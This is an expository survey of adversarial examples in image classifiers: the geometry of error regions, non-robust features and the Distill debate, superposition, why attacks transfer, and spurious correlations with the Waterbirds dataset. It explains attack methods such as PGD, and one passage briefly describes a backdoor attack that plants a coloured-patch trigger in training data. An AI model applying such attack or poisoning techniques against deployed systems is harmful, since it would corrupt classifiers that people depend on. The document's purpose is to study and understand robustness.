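With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 from the original, so an error at that distance would be unsurprising. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. A classifier that makes occasional mistakes under heavy noise should therefore have adversarial examples at very small distances.

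Real networks roughly followed the rule. Ford and colleagues tested ordinary networks, networks trained on noisy pictures, and one trained against attacks. For most pictures, the nearest known error was about as far away as a flat boundary would predict. When they added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, the network labelled it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The flat-boundary rule puts the poodle region 0.246 away, and PGD found it at 0.189. Another wrong label, "indri", was only 0.024 away. An MNIST network trained against attacks was an exception, because it became more robust to small changes but no better at classifying noisy digits.

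For pictures that are already noisy, a theorem guarantees that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error can't exceed the value in the formula, whatever the shape of the boundary. No such theorem covers clean pictures, for which the evidence is the measured fit. The result also doesn't explain why classifiers make errors in noise. Those errors can persist even after training on noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures.

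### The same pictures at several resolutions

Comparing MNIST with ImageNet can't isolate the effect of dimension, because the pictures differ in content as well as size. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reported experiments in which only the resolution changed. They shrank large pictures to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. The pictures were photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to trace to one of ten image generators. They trained 192 networks of four designs, with and without defences.

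They first estimated how localised each class is by fitting a box around its pictures, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary, and computing λ = −ln(volume)/n. A higher λ means a smaller box relative to the number of dimensions. This method needs more pictures than coordinates, so for this estimate they used pictures only 32 to 96 pixels wide and made at least 30,000 altered copies per class, using changes such as flipping, rotating and cropping.

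| Pictures | Average λ at width 32 | Average λ at width 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.28 | 2.70 |

Even the lowest of these averages makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues useless. A λ of 0.80 at width 32 implies a peak density of at least 10^1067. At that density, the bound gives no guarantee for ε below about 28, but a change of length 27.7 is enough to turn any picture of that size uniformly grey.

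The true values of λ are probably lower. The 30,000 seed pictures per class came from only 300 originals, and at width 96 they barely outnumber the 27,648 coordinates, which makes the box artificially thin in some directions. This may also explain part of the increase with resolution. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller before the bound became informative at the size of real attacks.

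The larger pictures were easier to attack, though they should have been safer if localisation were all that mattered. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly, and compared the most robust network at each resolution. From width 64 to width 400, this mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures. For food, the typical change to a pixel value fell from about 4.5 steps out of 255 to about 1.9.

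"Easier" here refers to the change per pixel. The total L2 length of the change grew for food, from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many coordinates. It grew about 2.7-fold, whereas the length needed against the best possible classifier would have grown 6.25-fold if the extra pixels had been copies, as in the enlarged digits. The change per pixel seems the fairer measure, since a viewer sees the whole picture at either size, but an attacker with a fixed L2 limit would find the larger food pictures harder to attack.

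Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real pictures or the design of neural networks. Localised classes permit a robust classifier only if they are also well separated, which the researchers consider practically impossible to check for photographs. One clue is that the effect was largest for the AI-generated pictures, where the networks probably depend on faint traces left by each generator. Higher resolution preserves more of this faint detail, so it may give networks more of what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, which predict the label but which small changes can reverse.

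### How much of image space a network labels "cat"

In a March 2026 paper, Salvatore and colleagues studied the dimension of the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, usually with at least 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample it, they start from an image of random pixels and follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in a class, such as "cat", until that confidence passes the threshold.

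They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are now the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This measure of dimension equals 3,072 if the samples vary equally in 3,072 directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. It was about 3,060 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

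CLIP, which learned from pictures and their accompanying text, gave a similar result. With full-size pictures, the images that CLIP matched closely to "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A string of random letters gave practically the same figure as the real descriptions, and all the samples looked like static.

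Salvatore and colleagues conclude from this that a network's "cat" region fills so much of image space that every picture lies close to it. They take the photographs to represent the images a person would call a cat, so by their count the human region has about 20 dimensions and the network's has thousands. I think the comparison is uneven, for two reasons.

Photographs are only a small sample of the images people accept as cats, which also include drawings, cats in impossible colours and cats behind static. Changing every pixel value in a clear photograph of a cat independently by a tiny amount produces images that all still show a cat and together extend in all 3,072 directions. Strictly speaking, then, the human region has full dimension too. The participation ratio barely reflects this, because it gives little weight to directions with little variation. If pixel values vary with a standard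 deviation of a quarter of their range, adding noise of 8 steps out of 255 raises a ratio of 10 only to about 10.3. Heavier noise and more unusual images of cats would raise it further, by an amount that depends on how often one samples them.

The other problem is that the samples start as random static, which already varies about equally in every direction. An undefended network needs only a small change to the static to become confident, so the samples remain mostly static and would show nearly full dimension almost regardless of the region's shape. The string of random letters fits this reading. Dimension also doesn't measure volume, since even a tiny ball in 3,072 dimensions has a participation ratio of 3,072.

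A simpler finding still holds. Almost every image of static is close to another image that the network confidently classifies as a cat and no person would. This extends the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues from individual cases to image space in general. Salvatore and colleagues also measured the distances starting from real photographs, and these were slightly shorter than the distances from static and closely tracked them.

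The main test compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. More robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, down to a participation ratio of about 250, and those regions lay further from random static. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, people can even recognise some samples from the classes with the lowest ratios (80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses). Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trend.

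This is good evidence that robustness and the measured dimension go together, but weaker evidence that high dimension causes the vulnerability. A robust network is designed to resist small changes to its input, so the search has to travel further from the static, and this alone would lower the measured dimension. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60–70% confident on CIFAR-10 pictures they classify correctly, whereas standard networks often exceed 95%. Sampling every network from several starting points, with a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence, would help separate these explanations.

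## Non-robust features: whether adversarial changes carry information about the class

Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary training teaches networks to use patterns that hardly vary in real pictures, because these patterns help to predict the label. On their account, the change that makes a network label a cat "dog" contains a pattern that people can't see but that also distinguishes ordinary photographs of dogs. Fixing flaws in training would then not be enough to remove adversarial examples, since a network that learned everything useful in its data would learn these patterns too.

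### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Their definitions build on the usefulness of a feature f, written E[y·f(x)], where E is the average over the data and the label y is +1 or −1.

- A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
- It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every picture: E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.
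- It is useful but non-robust if it agrees with the label on unaltered pictures, but the attacker can push the average below zero.

For a linear feature the attack subtracts a fixed amount, as Goh showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). With an L2 limit of ε, what remains is

E[y·f(x)] − ε/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the pictures along the feature's direction in image space. Take two features with a usefulness of 0.6 and a limit of 0.5. If one follows broad differences in brightness, with σ = 5, it keeps 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the other follows a fine ripple, with σ = 0.5, it drops to 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, and on average it now indicates the wrong class.

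Ilyas and colleagues also explain why a classifier would rely on the ripple. They analyse two classes that form bell-shaped clouds around opposite means. When the directions vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its class mean divided by its variance. Suppose one direction has means at ±1 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has means at ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their weights are 0.25 and 10. The second, fainter direction gets 40 times the weight because it separates the classes more reliably, but a change of only 0.2 along it moves a picture from one class's average to the other's.

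*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a related result for a small two-layer network trained on artificial data that contain both kinds of feature. Gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust kind, and training on attacked pictures shifts learning towards the robust kind. Both analyses assume that the data contain useful non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether photographs contain them.

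### Taking the non-robust features out of the training set

The aim of the first experiment was a training set in which only robust features predict the label. For CIFAR-10, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train a network on pictures that an attack has altered at each step to raise its loss (adversarial training), so that it relies on robust features. Treat the outputs of its last layer before the class scores as its list of features.
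2. For each training picture, say a cat, pick another training picture at random, say a ship.
3. Adjust the ship's pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until the robust network's features for it nearly match those for the cat.
4. Label the result "cat" and put it in the new training set.

Any feature that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as it was in the ship. Since the starting picture was chosen at random, such features no longer predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this "robustified" set, with no defence, and tested it on the original test pictures. As a control, they built another set the same way but with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

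| How the network was trained | Accuracy without attack | L2 limit 0.25 | L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training data raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller limit. The result also held for networks of a different design from the one that produced the pictures, so it didn't depend on that network's particular weights. But much of that network's robustness did not carry over, and more was lost at the larger limit.

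In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with AutoAttack and concluded that the robustified set gives a false sense of robustness. Their results support a milder conclusion, that the robustness is real but small and doesn't extend far beyond the kind of change the source network had learned to resist. At the L2 limit of 0.5, they measured 18.9% accuracy under attack, not far below the original 21.85%. They measured only 12.4% at an L-infinity limit of 4/255, but that limit allows larger changes, with an L2 length of up to 0.87.

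### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which *only* non-robust features should help:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training picture a target label. In one version the target is random. In the other it is the next class on the list, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
3. Run PGD for 100 steps, within an L2 limit of 0.5, to make the network assign the target label.
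4. Store the altered picture with its target label, and throw away the true label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered test pictures with their *correct* labels.

To a person, the shifted-label set shows cats labelled "deer" and dogs labelled "frog". Someone who learned the words from it would call every cat a deer and score 0% on the test. The network trained on it scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, and the one trained with random targets scored 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects, shifted labels gave 64.4% and random targets 87.9%. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 44% and 55%, respectively, on the replacement test set that Recht and colleagues had built, so quirks of the original test pictures don't explain the results.

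Ilyas and colleagues also scored the shifted-label network using the rule a person would have learned, counting "deer" as the right answer for a cat. The network scored only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the invisible changes than on the visible animals. When they made the changes with a *robust* network instead, the pattern reversed. A network trained on those images scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, as one would expect if the changes contained little hidden information about the class.

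### From the accuracies to the conclusion

The argument for non-robust features in real photographs goes roughly like this:

1. In the shifted-label set, everything that a person can see in a picture points to a label other than the one assigned to it.
2. A network that has trained only on this set still labels unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance.
3. So the set contains patterns that go with the assigned labels and that also predict the true labels of unaltered photographs.
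4. Only the perturbations connect the pictures with the assigned labels, so these patterns are in the perturbations.
5. The perturbations are small, yet they were enough to change what the patterns indicate. The patterns are therefore non-robust features.
6. An ordinary attack on an ordinary network produced them. So ordinary networks use non-robust features, and attacks work at least partly by changing them.

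*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes the alternative that step 3 excludes, in which the original network was merely oversensitive to some pattern unrelated to the class in real photographs. An attack could exploit that pattern, and a new network could learn it from the attacked pictures, but learning it would not help the new network on the test set.

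Their reply accompanied six comments that the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019. Four of these bear directly on the argument.

### Leaks

Step 4 fails if the perturbations also contain faint traces of *robust* features. This can happen with random target labels because the visible content starts out unrelated to the target, so even a slight push towards "dog" in some robust feature creates a link that a new network can learn. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much this leak could explain, using ten linear features that are provably robust to small changes. A classifier trained on the random-label set with only these features scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test, a substantial part of the 63.3%. Goh calls this a weak lower bound because non-linear robust features might explain more.

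From the shifted-label set, the same features gave only 6.81%, worse than guessing. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, so the robust features in that set still indicate the wrong class. Of the two sets' main results, the 43.7% is therefore the better evidence, although it is lower.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes over the data, kept the 18,768 training pictures that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these errors reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those labelled pictures recognised 91% of handwritten digits. On this reading, both sets of experiments are cases of distillation, in which one network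 learns what another knows by training on its answers.

Engstrom and colleagues accept most of this, but reply that the networks are passing on features, as they had hypothesised. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because green backgrounds often go with frogs, and a new network can then learn that green suggests "frog". The reply is convincing for the shifted-label set, because a fixed rule chose the labels. Knowledge from the original network could only enter through the pixels, and it had to hold for new photographs to raise the test score. But distillation doesn't always pass on something general. In a two-dimensional example, Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, and a second network trained only on attacked copies of them classified 23 of the original points correctly. The labels followed no rule, so the attacks had passed on what the first network had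 memorised.

### Adversarial examples that carry no class information

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can make adversarial changes that carry no information about the class. The method modifies PGD so that each step moves the picture towards the target label on the network under attack and towards the *correct* label on ten other networks trained on the same data. A change that made the picture more like the target class should push those ten towards the target label too, so the method discourages such changes.

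With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, these examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. They made a freshly trained network give the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with them. The network trained on them matched the correct labels 2.5% of the time and the shifted labels 75.9% of the time. It had learned to label cats as "deer", as a person taught with the same images and labels would.

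Nakkiran also describes a task whose data contain no brittle patterns. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a network had been trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such pictures, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. The same network was robust after a single pass over the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

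The original team replied that it had never meant to say that *all* adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do and that removing other causes won't remove those. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this, but they rule out the stronger claim that the title of the 2019 paper suggests. They also weaken the reply's argument that the 43.7% against 16.2% is a sign that networks rely more on the hidden patterns than on the visible ones. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD and the L-infinity limit, the new network scored 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so the visible patterns had more influence. Which patterns have more influence therefore depends on the attack, and perhaps on the network.

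Nakkiran calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for any robust feature one can write down a non-robust one that agrees with it on the data. Goh constructs one by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, one can add a tenth of the earlier brightness feature (usefulness 0.6, σ = 5) to a direction unrelated to the label (σ = 0.05). The mixture still has a usefulness of about 0.6, but under attack this falls to −0.4, as it does for the ripple. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though all of its useful content is robust.

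The shifted-label experiment can distinguish these cases, although the definition can't. An attack on the mixture would change only its useless part. The brightness would still indicate the original class, so a new network would learn to associate it with the wrong label. The 43.7% accuracy therefore requires features whose *useful* part is fragile. Goh and the original team agree that no definition yet captures this difference.

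### Whether the hidden patterns are parts of visible ones

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to dataset artefacts unrelated to what the picture shows. A small change to the image can erase that texture more easily than the whole dog.

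They trained a network on a shifted-label set, so that only non-robust features would help it, and tested it on *robustified* pictures, where only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should have done no better than chance. On test pictures made with robust networks, it scored 11.1% to 14.3% for CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 21.8% to 24.4% for nine ImageNet groups, where chance is 11.1%. The ImageNet result is fairly good evidence that the two kinds of feature overlap. The CIFAR-10 result is weak, and leftover non-robust features might explain it, since robustified pictures exclude them only approximately.

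Li and colleagues reached nearly the opposite view after testing whether non-robust features help when a network learns without labels. They used three methods: matching two altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. Each network learned from robustified pictures or from a "non-robust" set like the control set above, and a linear classifier on top then learned the labels. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across the three methods and ordinary labelled training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On a small version of ImageNet, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.645 with labelled training but only 0.074 with the matching method.

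Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and not "truly useful". Their standard for usefulness is stricter than predicting the label. Each picture in their non-robust set mostly looks like the random picture it was made from, whose class has nothing to do with the assigned label. A method that trains without labels will mainly represent that random picture, so its poor results are unsurprising. The experiment shows that networks need labels to pick out these faint patterns, but it doesn't show that the patterns fail to predict the class.

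### Superposition

A different explanation is based on how a network stores features. A layer with 512 outputs has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more than 512 features by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps usually cause little trouble because few features are active in any one picture. However, an attacker can activate combinations of features that never occur in real pictures.

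Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Let "cat" have the direction (1, 0), "dog" the direction (0, 1) and "truck" the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The layer multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds the results. The score for a class is the dot product of this total with the class's direction. A picture with feature strengths of 1 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0 for truck gives the total (1, 0.8). The cat score is 1 and the dog score is 0.8, so the network classifies the picture as "cat".

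Adding 0.2 of truck evidence changes the total to (0.88, 0.96), and the network classifies the image as "dog". The correct label is still "cat", because there is more evidence for a cat than for a dog and hardly any for a truck. With three dimensions and no overlap, the truck evidence would not have affected the cat and dog scores.

Stevinson and colleagues prove which attack of a given L2 size works best in a linear network of this kind. To turn class s into class t, change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

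wᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ),

where w is a class's direction. In the example this gives −1 for cat, +1 for dog and +1.4 for truck, so the most effective single change is to the class that has nothing to do with the decision. They trained networks to name the class with the most evidence after squeezing the input through a narrow layer, and compared the attacks that PGD found with the formula. The cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored 0.00. Such close agreement is partly built in, because PGD follows the gradient, and the gradient of a linear network is made of the same class directions. A more telling result is that when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at all.

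Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition (storing more features than a network has dimensions) affects vulnerability to attack, and vice versa. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features are in the data, the more of them a network stores and the larger the reconstruction error an attack can cause, apart from a dip where features sit in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features per dimension.

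The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-size network or measure it exactly, so Gorton and Lewis used a proxy. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features, on ImageNet networks with different levels of robustness. The autoencoders did better on the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. But a network that ignores non-robust features also has fewer features to store, so Ilyas and colleagues would predict the same result.

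Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They measured how much each attack changed the scores of the classes not involved in it, and compared these changes with the overlaps between class directions. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10, enough for one per class. The narrow layer had damaged the network with the higher correlation, whose ordinary accuracy was 58.7% instead of 89.3%. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions in use from 29 to 6. Overlap in the last layer therefore predicts little about attacks on CIFAR-10 networks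 that use at least one dimension per class. It could matter more for ImageNet, where the common network ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions.

### Why attacks transfer

If two networks learn the same non-robust features, a change to those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. Designs that learned better from the shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50 were also fooled more often, when trained normally, by that ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples also fit this account, since they don't transfer to other networks and a new network learns nothing about the class from them. Springer and colleagues found that attacks, especially those that aim for a particular wrong label, transfer best from a *slightly* robust network. They infer that different networks pick up different fragments of the same visible patterns,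 and that a little robustness makes the source network use the fragments that the networks share.

The fragile patterns a network picks up also depend on what it is trained to do. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred easily between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they shared a dataset and a design.

Superposition could explain why separate networks share weaknesses that aren't useful features. Stevinson and colleagues trained toy networks with seven classes in two dimensions and varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together. When the classes were independent, each network arranged its directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence came in fixed pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all seven classes in a ring, the networks arrived at nearly the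 same arrangement, and 98% transferred. These percentages come only from the toy task. In the vision transformers, separately trained networks also developed similar overlaps, with "cat" closer to "dog", for instance. The explanation requires this similarity, but the similarity doesn't show that the overlaps cause transfer between ordinary classifiers.

### Whether the two explanations compete

Each mechanism can produce adversarial examples without the other. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked has no hidden layer in which features could overlap, so its weakness can't come from superposition. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, the attacks disappear once the layer is wide enough, even though the data stay the same, so the weakness there comes from how the layer stores features. Stevinson and colleagues therefore say that superposition is sufficient for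 adversarial examples but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis go further and raise the possibility that it is the main cause, but their evidence comes from a single type of image network and can't establish this.

The explanations differ on what a perturbation contains. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a change towards "dog" adds something that predicts dogs in ordinary photographs. In the superposition example, most of the effect comes from truck evidence, which doesn't predict dogs. A new network that learned to link truck evidence with "dog" would do worse on real pictures, so interference alone can't explain the 43.7%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations combine useful features that interfere with one another. This is consistent with the formula, in which the dog evidence also rises. The toy task could be used to measure the balance between useful features and interference, because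 the evidence for every class is known. New networks could be trained on attacked inputs with the target labels, as in the shifted-label experiment, to see how their accuracy on ordinary inputs changes as the layer gets narrower.

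## Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Non-robust features mislead a classifier when someone alters the pixels. A classifier can also fail on unaltered pictures, when a feature it relies on no longer correlates with the label. If nearly all the ducks in a training set are on lakes, water predicts "duck". Changing every pixel value by 8 steps out of 255 won't hide a lake, so this feature withstands small perturbations, but it still misleads the classifier when the duck is in a wood.

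### What counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if it comes from chance or a shared cause and neither thing causes the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phases of the moon. Changing the tide wouldn't change the moonlight, but moonlight can help predict the tides and will continue to do so because both depend on the moon.

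*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions an opposite case from medicine, a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The cancer caused the ink, through the doctor's judgement, so the statistical definition doesn't count the correlation as spurious. But the marks will be missing if the network is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

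Knowing whether a correlation is causal doesn't settle whether a classifier can rely on it. Bell and Wang surveyed machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers mostly objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or could do social harm.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines spurious correlations and shortcuts relative to a task. Someone wants to predict a target, such as the kind of bird in a picture, and considers only some of the picture's features a proper basis for the answer. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious. A classifier takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

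On this account, some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between ducks and lakes. Others come from how people collect the data, for instance if every waterbird photograph carries the photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does. Correlations of this second kind are usually accidental, but an attacker can create them on purpose. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker adds training pictures that have a small coloured patch and the label "horse". The trained network then classifies any picture containing the patch as a horse.

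A feature that people want a classifier to use, such as a duck's bill, is usually called a core feature. It belongs to the object or condition in question, and it keeps predicting the label when the setting changes. Some features belong to the object but stop predicting the label when the setting changes. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, imagine a classifier that separates white swans from bears by colour. Whiteness is a property of the swan, but the classifier will get polar bears wrong.

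Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its results. Among all the decision rules that fit the training pictures, some also do well on new pictures from the same source. A shortcut is one of these that fails on pictures from a different source, where the intended rule still works. The two definitions usually agree, but they can disagree in both directions:

- A classifier that recognises ducks by the lake has taken a shortcut in Steinmann's sense even if it only ever sees ducks on lakes. Under the other definition, someone has to find a test that it fails.
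- A classifier that recognises swans by their whiteness has taken a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because polar bears defeat it. Under Steinmann's definition, this depends on whether colour is on the list of relevant features.

A third definition, by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, requires the spurious attribute to occur with more than one label in the training set. They also call the attribute "non-predictive" of the label, which can't be literally true of the training data if the two are correlated. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect. The network that told stars from moons by their position is an example. Each position occurred with only one label in training, so the definition of Ye and colleagues would exclude one of the clearest shortcuts in the literature.

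"Confounder" also has two meanings. In the study of causes, it means a common cause of two things. For Steinmann and colleagues, the confounder is a bird's build and abilities, which cause both its habitat and its classification as a waterbird. Many machine-learning papers instead use the word for the lake. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the causal meaning and calling the lake a shortcut feature. They add that dealing with confounders won't remove every shortcut. With the ink marks, for example, the cancer led to the doctor's suspicion, which led to the ink, so there was no common cause.

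### When habitat is good evidence

Suppose that 95% of photographed waterbirds and 5% of photographed landbirds are on water. By Bayes' rule, seeing water then multiplies the odds that a bird is a waterbird by 0.95/0.05, or 19. A birdwatcher trying to identify a bird in a blurred photograph from the same area would therefore have good reason to use the water as evidence.

The factor of 19 describes where the photographs come from, though, not the birds. At a zoo where every enclosure has a pond, landbirds are on water as often as waterbirds, so the factor drops to 1. A classifier that still applies the factor of 19 will label most of the zoo's landbirds as waterbirds, even though their bills and feet are as informative as before.

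Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task is to classify pictures by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird is the spurious feature. So nobody can tell which correlations in a dataset are spurious without knowing what the classifier is for and where people will use it.

### Two ways for a feature to fail

A small perturbation and a change of setting test different things, and a feature can survive either one without surviving the other.

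| | Still predicts the label in a new setting | Stops predicting the label in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| **A small perturbation can't reverse it** | The outline of a duck's body and bill | The lake behind the duck |
| **A small perturbation can reverse it** | The fine texture of a duck's feathers | Faint noise from the one camera that took most of the duck pictures |

Spurious features are in the right-hand column and non-robust features are in the bottom row. There is some evidence that some non-robust features aren't spurious (bottom left). The shifted-label network of Ilyas and colleagues did far better than guessing on the replacement CIFAR-10 test set too, but that set differed only mildly from the original, so the result doesn't show that such features survive larger shifts. For features that are both spurious and non-robust (bottom right), Geirhos and colleagues mention shortcut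 features made of fine patterns that are almost invisible to people.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe adversarial examples as partly a consequence of shortcut learning. This fits their definition of a shortcut, since they count adversarial attacks among the harder tests a shortcut can fail. By that definition, a classifier that relies on feather texture can also be using a shortcut, even though the texture is part of the duck.

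The row a pattern belongs in can depend on the norm. Geirhos and colleagues cite decision rules that use only a single pixel. Suppose this pixel is white for one class and black for the other in greyscale images. Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the pixel can barely change, but a change with an L2 length of 1 can turn it from white to black.

### The Waterbirds dataset

To study reliance on backgrounds under controlled conditions, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and divided them into waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and similar species) and landbirds (all the rest). Then they pasted each bird onto a picture of either open water or a forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a paper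 on a method for handling spurious correlations, lists the number of training pictures in each group:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

Consider a rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. It is right exactly when the bird and the background agree, so its accuracy equals the share of pictures where they do:

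- With the training mix, it scores (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795, or 95.0%.
- If each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, it scores 50%.
- If every bird is on the wrong background, it scores 0%.

An ordinary test set has the same mix as the training set, so the rule would score about 95% there and look like a good bird classifier. Worst-group accuracy exposes it. Each combination of label *y* and spurious attribute *a* (here, the background) forms a group *g*, and worst-group accuracy is

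min over *g* of P(f(x) = y | *g*),

the accuracy in whichever group the classifier does worst. The background rule scores 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on other images and trained it on these pictures in the standard way. They tested it on a set where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. This set has 5,794 pictures, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Average accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, was 97.3%, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

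This barely shows in the average because the smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up only 1.2% of the training data. If that was the worst group, a 40% error rate there adds less than half a percentage point to the average error.

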